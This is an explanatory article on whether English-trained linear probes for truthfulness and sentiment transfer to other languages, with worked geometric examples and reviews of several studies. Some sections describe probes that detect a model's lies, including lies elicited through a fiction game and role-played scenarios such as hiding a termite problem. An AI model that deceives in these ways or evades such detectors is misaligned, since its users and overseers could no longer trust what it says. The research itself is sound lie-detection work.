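# Cross-lingual transfer of English-trained sentiment and truthfulness probes

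## What does it mean for an English-trained probe to work in another language?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to sort text by some concept, such as whether a statement is true or false or whether a film review is favourable or hostile, without changing the model. If a simple probe sorts new examples well, the numbers contain information about the concept, regardless of what the model outputs. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied probing to the truthfulness of language models in 2023.

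Most of this research has used English text. A cross-lingual transfer experiment takes a probe fitted on English and applies it, unchanged, to the same model's activity on German, Thai or Swahili. It can be a mistake to infer from a good score that all the model's languages share one representation of truth, or of sentiment, or to infer from a bad score that they don't. Interpreting the score requires knowing what a probe measures and what its score should be compared with.

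### Layers, activations and where to read

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, the model they focus on, each activation has 4,096 entries. The early layers deal mostly with the wording of the input and the last layers mostly with the wording of the output. The layers between these are called the middle layers, though their boundaries are not sharp.

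Anyone who fits a probe has to pick a token and a layer. For whole statements, the usual choice is the last token. In these models, an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the last token is the first place where an activation can reflect the whole statement. An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) supports this choice. Marks and Tegmark prompted Meta's LLaMA-2 models to label statements about cities as true or false, then copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. This technique, activation patching, shows which activations the answer depends on. The copies that affected the answer were at the city's name, the last word of the statement, the punctuation mark after it, and the very end of the prompt.

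One truthfulness study read the model's activations at the punctuation mark ending each statement. At the last word, the main variation in activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. The choice of token matters more outside English because the last token, though easy to find in every language, is not always the same kind of token. An English statement about where a city is ends with the country, its Japanese translation ends with a verb, and Thai normally has no full stop. Sentiment studies sometimes use a different position. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) fitted its directions to activations at the adjective in a film review.

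Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because its activations for true and false statements differ most, relative to the spread within each class. This choice relied on labelled data, so in a transfer experiment it matters which language the labels came from.

### Two ways to fit a linear probe

Good training examples differ in the concept being probed and in little else. For truth, a widely used dataset is Cities, by Marks and Tegmark. From a public list of world cities, they kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants and dropped city-states and cities that share a name with another. They put each remaining city into the sentence "The city of [city] is in [country]", once with the right country and once with a wrong one. For example, the dataset pairs "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" with "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how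 often each country occurs in the true statements, because otherwise a probe could have learned that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. The dataset has 1,496 statements. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues give the pair "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible".

A linear probe assigns each activation h a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as "true" (or "positive"), and a score below zero as "false" (or "negative"). Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, called the concept direction, and w·h measures how far along it an activation lies. The constant b sets the threshold, the point along that direction that separates the two labels. The distinction between w and b explains much of the trouble with transfer.

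Logistic regression finds both by optimisation. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the correct labels of the training examples get the highest probability it can give them. The mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation:

w = mean activation of the positives − mean activation of the negatives

This recipe does not determine b. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the mean of the whole dataset from every activation, so that the threshold can be zero. Bürger and colleagues instead keep the mean-difference direction and learn a threshold by fitting a logistic regression to the single number w·h.

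Logistic regression and the mean-difference method can return different directions from the same data. Suppose, for example, that the statements also vary in how well known the city is, and that the direction for fame is not perpendicular to the direction for truth. Unlike the mean-difference probe, logistic regression will tilt w to reduce the interference from fame. Marks and Tegmark tested the effect of this tilt by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They added each probe's truth direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B moved towards the answers it gives for true ones. The mean-difference direction from Cities moved it 77% of the way and the logistic-regression direction moved it 13%, although the two probes classified those statements about equally well.

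A further reason the tilt matters in another language is that it depends on how the English activations spread out, and Thai activations may spread differently. Marks and Tegmark correct for the spread in one version of the mean-difference probe, which multiplies w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, and they use that version only when the test items come from the dataset they trained on.

### The transfer experiment and its measures

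To test transfer, researchers fit a probe on English activations and freeze w and b. They translate the test items, run them through the same model, and use the frozen probe to score the activations at the same layer and reading position. This is zero-shot transfer if the probe had no labelled examples from the target language. They then fit an own-language probe on labelled examples in the target language and score it on the same test items.

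A transfer score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe trained in the target language does on that language. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) fitted probes for grammatical against ungrammatical verb agreement in seventeen languages, using XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model. In four of them the probe did no better than guessing on its own language: accuracy was 0.375 in Hindi, 0.433 in Urdu, 0.493 in Turkish and 0.497 in Arabic, where chance is 0.5. A poor transfer score for Hindi would not show whether Hindi and English share a direction, because the method found no working direction in Hindi. Almost all the languages had 180 training examples, which may have been too few for some of them, though Basque reached 0.755 with 163.

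Researchers use several measures, which can disagree. Accuracy is the share of items on the correct side of the threshold, and random guessing scores 50% when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly drawn positive item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and a value near 0 means mostly reversed ordering. Bürger and colleagues found a direction in LLaMA3-8B with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on statements containing "not".

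The transfer gap is the own-language probe's score minus the transferred probe's score on the same items. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026), a study of speech models, averages this gap over every pairing of languages by subtracting the mean cross-language score from the mean same-language score. The drop from a probe's English score is a different measure. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that an English-trained probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer, a lower-resource language (one with little text in the model's training data, though studies draw the line differently). How much of that drop is a transfer gap depends on how well a Khmer-trained probe does on Khmer. The own-language and transferred probes can also both score too high if the wording of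 the items gives the label away, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a decoder on wording alone as a floor.

The last measure, the cosine between two probes' directions, requires no test items. It is w₁·w₂ divided by the product of the two lengths, and it equals 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so even a moderate cosine is evidence of some relation. Tigges and colleagues compared sentiment directions in GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model, and found a cosine of 0.99 between the logistic-regression and mean-difference directions, and 0.83 between mean difference and a clustering method that used no labels. No method's direction had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction.

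A cosine slightly below 1 between an English and a Turkish probe doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between the languages, because two probes trained on different samples of English would also have a cosine below 1. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) checked for this sampling effect in probes with 32 training pairs per moral concept and 2,048 dimensions. He redrew the training pairs 200 times, refit the probes, and took the cosine of each new direction with the original, counting a direction as stable if the average exceeded 0.8. By that standard, a cosine of 0.8 between an English and a Turkish probe might be due entirely to sampling noise.

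The study that follows the protocol most closely tests probes for mathematical success rather than truth or sentiment. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem before it began its answer. They translated 3,000 English problems into nine languages and kept all versions of a problem in the same split, so that no problem could appear in English in training and in Swahili at test. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the English-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.729 across the nine languages, compared with 0.758 for probes trained on each language, a transfer gap of 0.029. The transfer still relied on some target-language data, because they chose the layer using labelled validation examples in all nine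 languages.

### A shared direction and a usable threshold

A frozen probe uses the same direction w and bias b in the new language as in English. It classifies accurately only if the positive examples lie further along w than the negative ones and the threshold set by b falls between the two groups. An example with two dimensions instead of four thousand shows how either condition can fail.

Suppose the English activations of true statements are scattered around the point (1, 0) and those of false statements around (−1, 0), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each axis. The probe's score is the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0), and its threshold is 0. The average true statement scores 1, which is two standard deviations above the threshold, so the probe classifies about 98% of true statements correctly and, by symmetry, about 98% of false ones. The AUROC is the probability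 that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The difference between their scores averages 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the AUROC is about 0.998.

Now suppose the same model processes the same statements in another language.

**Case A is an offset.** Every activation in the new language moves by (3, 0), because the model also encodes the input language, and that encoding happens to lie along the first axis. The class means are now (4, 0) and (2, 0). Nearly all statements score above 0, so the probe labels nearly all of them true, and accuracy is 50%. The separation between true and false statements is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.998. Subtracting the language's own mean, (3, 0), from each activation brings the accuracy back to 98%.

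A language offset is the difference between the average activations of two languages, regardless of the concept. It adds the same amount, w·offset, to every probe score, just as a change in b would. An offset of (0, 3) would not have changed the scores, since this probe has zero weight on the second axis. A probe can therefore transfer perfectly between two languages that are far apart in activation space.

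**Case B** is a rotation without an offset. The line from false to true has turned by 60 degrees, so the class means are about (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They are as far apart as in English, and a probe trained in the new language reaches 98%. The English probe measures only the first axis, which captures half of that separation, so its accuracy is about 84% and its AUROC about 0.92. The cosine between the English and own-language directions is 0.5. Subtracting the mean changes nothing because the mean is already zero.

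In **Case C**, the signal is weak. The direction is the same as in English, with a cosine of 1, but the contrast is a quarter as large, with class means at (0.25, 0) and (−0.25, 0), and the noise is unchanged. The English probe gets about 69% of the statements right, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The overlap between the classes prevents an own-language probe from doing any better, however many labelled examples it gets, so the transfer gap is zero.

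| New language | Cosine with English direction | Accuracy, English probe | AUROC, English probe | Accuracy, own-language probe | Transfer gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 1 | 98% | 0.998 | 98% | 0 |
| A: offset of (3, 0) | 1 | 50% | 0.998 | 98% | 48 points |
| B: rotation by 60° | 0.5 | 84% | 0.92 | 98% | 14 points |
| C: contrast at a quarter | 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 69% | 0 |

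The offset lowers accuracy the most but is the easiest failure to repair. With the weak signal, the English direction carries over perfectly and there is no transfer gap, but a researcher who saw only the drop from 98% to 69% might well report that the direction does not carry over. The transferred score alone also cannot distinguish rotation from weakness. If the contrast shrank to a half instead of a quarter, the English probe would score 84% with an AUROC of 0.92, exactly as it does after a 60-degree rotation. The own-language probe can distinguish them because it reaches 98% after the rotation but only 84% with the halved contrast.

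Real activations can combine all three changes, with less regular noise, but measurements still show the separation between direction and threshold. The English-trained probes of Paganelli and colleagues kept most of their ability to rank problems, as the small gap in AUROC shows, but their scores became much less reliable as probabilities. The average distance between predicted and observed success rates was 0.125 for the transferred probe and 0.031 for the own-language probes. Thresholds can fail to transfer even within English. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, for medical statements, a threshold tuned on one register does not carry over to another even where the AUROC does. Bürger and colleagues also found that affirmative and negated English statements need slightly different thresholds. The reported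 accuracy of a transferred probe thus depends heavily on how the experimenters set the threshold, and AUROC does not measure whether that threshold would have worked.

Mean subtraction is the usual remedy for an offset. Xiao and colleagues compute the mean activation of the source language and of the target language on parallel questions, and add the difference,

Δμ = mean(source) − mean(target),

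to every test activation in the target language. In Case A, Δμ is (−3, 0). The method needs text in the target language but no labels, so the transfer remains zero-shot in the sense used here.

Subtracting each language's mean assumes that the two languages have a similar balance of classes. Suppose that nine in ten of the statements available in the language of Case A are true. The mean then shifts towards the true class, from (3, 0) to (3.8, 0), and subtracting it puts the true class at 0.2 and the false class at −1.8. The frozen probe, with its cut at 0, labels about a third of the true statements false. Its accuracy is 69%, whereas labelling every statement true would score 90%. If the English training data had the same nine-to-one mix and had been centred the same way, the English classes would also sit at 0.2 and −1.8, the fitted cut would lie between them, and the imbalance would do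 no harm.

The assumption holds for a translated copy of Cities because translation preserves truth values, so half of the statements are true in any language. It is less safe for reviews collected separately in each language, and it fails badly for some other concepts. For example, Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of Paganelli and colleagues' test problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili. If that model's activations have a direction for success, the difference between the English and Swahili means will lie partly along it, and subtraction would remove some of what the probe is meant to detect.

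Xiao and colleagues found that mean subtraction, on balanced and parallel data, substantially improved transfer across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B but did not close the gap to the own-language probes. They attribute the remaining gap to differences in orientation between the languages and to uneven stretching along individual dimensions. Shifting the mean cannot correct either of these.

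## Do English-trained truth probes work in other languages?

Bürger and colleagues tested English-trained truth probes on German while trying to explain why an earlier probe had failed on some English statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere. A change of language could reveal the same problem in a probe, and Bürger and colleagues' explanation for negation extends easily to language.

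### A truth direction that flips under negation

They approximate each activation by a sum of three parts:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the dataset the statement comes from, such as Cities. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues find the two vectors by minimising the total squared distance between the activations the formula predicts and the actual ones.

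The table shows a simplified two-dimensional case with μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). The sentences come from their datasets.

| Statement | Truth and form | Position | Score along (1, 1) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. | true, affirmative | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'. | false, affirmative | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'. | true, negated | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
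| The Spanish word 'ola' does not mean 'wave'. | false, negated | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained on affirmative statements is fitted only to the first two rows. The direction that best separates them is t_G + t_P, or (1, 1), and both negated statements score zero along it. In general, the score of a true negated statement minus that of a false one along t_G + t_P is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². The affirmative-only probe therefore can't separate true from false negated statements if the two vectors are equally long, and it scores the false ones higher if t_P is longer.

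The remedy is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Subtracting the mean of the false statements from the mean of the true ones then cancels the t_P terms and leaves 2t_G. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separates true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements.

The sentences in the table come from the sp_en_trans dataset. Despite what the name might suggest, all 354 of its statements are English sentences about Spanish vocabulary. A probe that succeeds on them has transferred to a new topic within English.

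### The German test

Bürger and colleagues used six English datasets of affirmative statements about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. They paired each dataset with a negated version. For the German test, they machine-translated the first 50 statements of each dataset and their negations, 600 in total, with DeepL. Bürger, a native speaker, checked every translation. The false statements include "Die Stadt Ajmer liegt in Russland" (the city of Ajmer is in Russia) and "Feuer braucht keinen Sauerstoff zum Brennen" (fire needs no oxygen to burn). The researchers read the activations of the chat version of LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, over the last token, as they had for English.

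They compared four linear probes, all trained only on English affirmative and negated statements. Two are the logistic regression and mean-difference probes. The third, contrast-consistent search, uses no truth labels and instead looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts. The fourth is their own method, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD). It first estimates t_G, then uses logistic regression to find a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. A final logistic regression gives the verdict from each activation's positions along these two directions. Including the second position lets the threshold along t_G differ between affirmative and negated statements.

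Two English tests give an idea of how robust the four probes are. In the first, the probes were trained without one topic and then tested on it. In the second, the model played roles such as an estate agent with a termite problem to hide, and the probes had to distinguish 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies.

| Probe | Accuracy, unseen English topic | Accuracy, role-played lies in English |
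|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Mean difference | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD's accuracy on German statements is "only a few percentage points lower" than on their English counterparts. They repeated the analysis on five other models (LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B) and report similar results. The base version wasn't trained as a chat assistant, so the pattern doesn't depend on that training.

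The German result is stronger evidence than a high AUROC would be, because TTPD's threshold also comes from English. A large offset along t_G, as in Case A, would have lowered its accuracy towards 50%. A threshold can do worse than this even within English. One learned on other topics labelled about 200 of the 1,496 statements in Cities as true when they were false, although t_G ranked every true statement in that dataset above every false one.

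There are two reasons not to read much into the exact size of the drop. First, Bürger and colleagues measured it from the English score and trained no German probe for comparison, so the transfer gap is unknown. The gap can't be large, because it can't exceed the English probe's error rate on German. Second, the test set is small. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points for 600 independent statements and about 4 points for a single dataset of 50. The error bars Bürger and colleagues report don't include this uncertainty, because they come from retraining each probe on 20 random samples of the English data.

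The training and test items may also overlap. For the unseen-topic test, they withheld the tested topic from training. They don't mention doing this for the German test, so the probes were probably trained on the English originals of many German test statements. This matters most for logistic regression. The twelve datasets contribute equally and the smallest has 164 statements, so the training set has at most 1,968 statements. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always fit so few points perfectly, whatever their labels. Some of what it fits may be specific to individual facts and reappear in their translations. The split that Paganelli and colleagues used avoids this problem.

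German is also an easy language to transfer to. The words "Ajmer" and "China" are the same in both languages, a German statement about a city ends with the country and a full stop, as in English, and German usually negates with a separate word, *nicht* or *kein*. If the model retrieves a city's country from the city's name, it may do so similarly in both languages because the tokens are similar. Testing a language in another script would rule out that explanation.

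### Does German have its own truth direction?

An English-trained probe can do well on German even if German has a somewhat different truth direction from English. Bürger and colleagues looked for such a difference with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They first subtracted each dataset's mean from its activations, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each dataset, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth.

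With English affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance in these averages. With negated statements added, the first two components explained more than 60%, and they nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding either the German statements or English statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a significant third component.

To see what this finding rules out, suppose that language affects the truth direction in the way negation does. The formula then gets another term:

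activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P + τ·ℓ·t_L

where ℓ is +1 for English and −1 for German. An English-trained probe would find t_G + t_L, whereas the right direction for German would be t_G − t_L. If t_L were as long as t_G, the English probe would fail on German completely, for the same reason that the affirmative-only probe fails on "not". A t_L of that size would also have been plain to see as a third component, so the German data count strongly against it.

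They are much weaker evidence against a small t_L. If t_L were a quarter as long as t_G, t_P were as long as t_G, and all three were perpendicular, the third component would hold only about 3% of the variance these terms produce. That would be hard to notice when up to 40% of the variance in the English averages lies outside the first two components. Yet the English and German directions would be 28 degrees apart. With the noise level of the earlier two-dimensional example, a German-trained probe would get 98% of German statements right and the English-trained one 96%. The slightly lower accuracy on German and the missing third component are therefore compatible with either one shared direction or a moderate rotation. The cosine between a German-trained probe and the English one could distinguish these two cases.

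The analysis also doesn't measure the offset between the languages, because subtracting each dataset's mean removes it. The English-trained classifier's accuracy is the evidence that the offset is harmless.

Bürger and colleagues also found that when they removed both t_G and t_P from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a probe trained on what remained of the affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics. The activations for Cities evidently contain features that track truth for that topic alone. This matters for designing cross-lingual tests, because a probe trained on one topic will pick up some of these features, and if it then succeeds on a translation of the same topic, those features may be the reason. Bürger and colleagues reduce this problem by training on equal numbers of statements from six topics,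 although their German statements cover the same six.

### Lies on instruction in four languages

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies reached an AUROC of 1.000 in languages further from English (Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German), with the prompts matched for length. However, this probe detects something different from Bürger and colleagues' probes. They gave the model finished statements and tested whether its activations distinguish true ones from false ones. Nyoma had the model answer questions and tested whether its activations distinguish honest answers from lies that the prompt called for.

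In the English experiments, Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts each in geography (the capitals of countries), science and history. The prompt for an honest answer was a short, direct question, while the prompt for a lie proposed a fictional game in which the correct answer is wrong and told the model to stay in character. The probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation, about 70% of the way through the layers. When trained on one field and tested on another, it had an AUC of 1.000 in all six combinations.

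In this design, all of the lies and none of the honest answers come with the fiction game, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the game rather than whether the answer is false. Nyoma raises this objection to the cross-field result, noting that all the lie prompts share one template. The objection applies equally if the prompts in other languages are translations of that template. Such a probe would still transfer across languages, which would be of some interest, but the concept it detected would be closer to "we are playing make-believe" than to "this is false".

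Matching the prompts for length removes one difference between the two conditions. In a related English experiment, Nyoma did this by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the start of the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens. The main difference remains, because one prompt is still a direct question and the other is still an invitation to play a game.

Two of Nyoma's other results suggest that the probe only detects information already stated in the prompt. First, the AUC across fields was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the early ones, where the model has had few steps to determine that an answer is false. Second, steering failed. Adding the deception direction to an honest run never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a deceptive run never restored the truth in eight more. If the model used this direction to produce lies, steering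 should have had some effect, although it can also fail because the strength or layer was badly chosen.

A better test would vary the instruction and the falsehood separately. Nyoma proposes training on the fiction game and testing on a bluffing game, in which the model invents its own falsehood. The study has one similar result, from a comparison between models. A probe trained on one family of models detected deception in two others with a mean AUC of 0.933. When the way of eliciting the lie also changed, the mean fell to 0.821, so only some of the signal carried over to the new format.

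In Bürger and colleagues' role-play tests, the model lied mostly in scenarios that gave it a reason to, so a probe could also have been detecting the incentive rather than the lie. They therefore looked at honest replies in scenarios with an incentive to lie, which a probe that detected only the incentive would label as lies. TTPD labelled 82% of these replies truthful on average over its training runs, and logistic regression 62%, but there were only six such replies. Their German test doesn't have this problem because the German statements come with no instructions.

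Even if Nyoma's probe does detect falsehood, we can't infer much from a perfect AUC about how similar the languages are. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a 60-degree rotation lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.92. If the two classes were three times as far apart with the same noise, the AUROC after that rotation would be 1.000 to three decimals, so we couldn't detect the rotation from the score. We also couldn't use the score to rank the languages when the items are this easy, because Chinese could be much further from English than German is and both would still get 1.000.

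Small samples add to the uncertainty. In the cross-field tests, 12 lies and 12 honest answers form 144 pairs, and an AUC of 1.000 means the probe ordered every pair correctly. But the pairs reuse the same 24 activations, so they are not independent. For comparison, twelve successes in twelve independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% level.

### True and false statements in eight languages

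*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) covers more languages but doesn't test transferred probes. Its method and the nine others it is compared with all use the probabilities that a model assigns to text, rather than the model's activations. The study does measure how well models' outputs separate true from false statements in each language, which affects what one should expect of a probe.

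Their method requires no training. It computes the probability of a statement twice, after a prompt that introduces a factual statement and after one that introduces a non-factual statement. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, adjusted for length and averaged over five pairs of prompts. Rare words lower a statement's probability under both prompts, so much of their effect cancels. The strongest competing method prompts the model with a question about whether the statement is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False".

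The statements come from a dataset by Xiao and colleagues, which has about 6,000 statements on six topics, each available in all eight languages. The table gives AUROCs averaged over topics, prompts and twelve sizes of Qwen and Gemma models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Language | AUROC, contrast between prompts | AUROC, asking "true or false" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.778 | 0.744 |
| Spanish | 0.731 | 0.720 |
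| French | 0.714 | 0.708 |
| German | 0.708 | 0.707 |
| Italian | 0.701 | 0.709 |
| Portuguese | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Thai | 0.601 | 0.628 |
| Hindi | 0.581 | 0.640 |

The European languages have similar scores, and Hindi and Thai score well below them under both methods. A score of about 0.6 from an English-trained truth probe in Hindi might therefore reflect a weak signal, as in Case C, rather than a wrong direction. The output scores don't set an upper limit for probes, because activations can contain information that the outputs don't reflect. In English, Bürger and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.98 on simple factual statements, compared with 0.778 in the table, but they used a different model and trained on truth labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

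Srey and colleagues also tried to raise the scores in German and Hindi by fine-tuning. For each translated statement, they trained the model to reproduce the difference between the two log-probabilities it originally gave the English version. This requires parallel text but no truth labels in the target language. With Qwen-3.5-4B, the AUROC (where 100 is perfect) on held-out statements rose from 57.0 to 70.5 in Hindi and from 85.0 to 87.4 in German. The English figure was 87.9. Training the model to match both log-probabilities, rather than just their difference, left Hindi at 57.1 and lowered German to 75.9.

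This resembles the distinction between a language offset and a concept direction. A Hindi sentence can be less probable than its English translation under both prompts without changing the truth score, just as an offset perpendicular to a probe's direction doesn't change the probe's scores. The resemblance is only geometric, because fine-tuning changes the model, while a transferred probe is applied to an unchanged model. The gain in Hindi does suggest that the poor initial score was not entirely due to missing knowledge.

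### The languages without a test

The two tests of English-trained probes cover German, Russian, Chinese and Spanish, which all have a great deal of text online, and include no lower-resource language. Only the German test uses plain statements without any instruction to lie, so the direct evidence that an English-trained probe for the truth of statements works in another language comes from one close relative of English. Researchers have fitted separate truth probes in 16 languages, but that experiment doesn't show how well an English-trained probe works in other languages.

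Researchers could run a broader test with Xiao and colleagues' parallel statements. They could train a probe on English, keep the test facts out of training in every language, and compare the frozen English probe with probes trained on Hindi and Thai, where the models' outputs are weakest. Negated statements would make the test harder in some languages than in others. Turkish usually marks negation inside the verb, so there may be no separate token for "not", and the polarity direction that TTPD learns from English might not detect the negation.

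## Do English-trained sentiment probes work in other languages?

Studies of sentiment and emotion cover some languages that truth-probe studies do not, including Danish and Hindi. But few of them train a probe on English alone and then score it on another language without further training. The experiment most similar in design to the German truth test covers a few paragraphs of French and reports no score.

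### A direction from sixty English adjectives

Tigges and colleagues made their English training data from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling the two blanks with either two positive words or two negative ones. They compared several ways of finding a sentiment direction, including K-means clustering, which uses no labels. K-means splits the activations at the adjectives into two groups so that each activation is as close as possible to its group's average. The line between the two averages is the sentiment direction. The direction they later applied to French came from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives.

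They first checked the directions on ordinary English. In GPT2-small, they took the web-text tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% along each direction and had GPT-4 classify each as positive or negative from its context. The K-means direction agreed with GPT-4 on 78% of these tokens, and the logistic-regression direction on 89%. Then they tested whether a model uses such a direction. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, they took positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the component of the model's activations along the direction. The swap reversed the model's prediction in 17% of cases with the mean-difference direction, and in 54% with a direction they had optimised for such swaps. Swapping worked best near the middle of the model.

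Tigges and colleagues tested French by taking the opening paragraphs of *Harry Potter* in French and colouring each token by its position along the English sentiment direction. The colours looked right to them in the intermediate layers of Pythia-2.8B. They saw no such pattern in the first couple of layers, which they attributed to poor tokenization of French words. A tokenizer built mainly on English splits many French words into fragments, and the model takes a few layers to combine these into meaningful units. They add that none of their models is very good at French and that Pythia-2.8B was the smallest to show hints of transfer, although they also show the French passage coloured using layer 7 of the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

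This is zero-shot transfer, since the direction came from English alone. It is only an illustration, because the test uses one passage and has no accuracy figure or French probe for comparison. The paper warns that looking at coloured text can't replace a statistical test. French also makes the test easier, because a passage could look correctly coloured partly due to words spelt the same in English, such as *horrible* and *terrible*.

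Researchers were reusing English sentiment classifiers in other languages before they began probing generative models. They took a multilingual encoder such as mBERT or XLM-R, which turns text into vectors but doesn't generate text, trained a small classifier on its vectors for English reviews, and ran that classifier on text in other languages. If the encoder is frozen, the classifier is a probe in the sense used here. Many studies also fine-tuned the encoder on the English reviews, so their scores apply to the retrained encoder.

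### Sentence embeddings in English and Danish

Literary scholars who want to trace how the mood of a story rises and falls need a continuous score. For this purpose, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) proposed concept vector projection, a more recent method in this tradition, in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*. It is a mean-difference probe without a threshold. It scales the direction v to length one and gives a sentence with vector e the score e·v.

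The vectors come from paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, a sentence-embedding model with 278 million parameters that represents each sentence as a single vector. Its developers trained it on translated sentences so that a sentence and its translation would get nearly the same vector. If they succeeded, any direction that works in English will also work in the other language. Generative models such as LLaMA and Pythia are trained to predict the next token, so any agreement between their activations for two languages is a by-product. Good transfer in the embedding model therefore shows that its training worked, but is little evidence about transfer in generative models.

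The 2025 study used Fiction4, a corpus of 6,300 sentences and lines of verse from Danish church hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales in Danish, Ernest Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. At least two people had rated each sentence or line for sentiment. Lyngbaek and colleagues built the vector from 204 positive and 168 negative sentences of this bilingual corpus, so it was not an English-trained probe. They compared its scores with the human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for the hymns and 0.66 for the fairy tales, and in English it was 0.62 for Hemingway and 0.70 for Plath. The correlation between two human raters of this corpus is about 0.63. A model fine-tuned on Danish literature reached 0.72 on the fairy tales but only 0.26 on Hemingway and 0.16 on Plath.

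In a follow-up study, *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) tested English-only vectors. They kept the same embedding model and added two English corpora to Fiction4. One was EmoBank, which has 10,062 sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides (1990–2008), and the other was a set of 2,895 Facebook posts (2012–2013). They built one vector from each of the three corpora and used each vector to score all three. To build the vectors, they counted a sentence as positive or negative if its rating was at least one standard deviation above or below the corpus average.

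| Scored corpus | Vector from Fiction4 (English and Danish) | Vector from EmoBank (English) | Vector from Facebook (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

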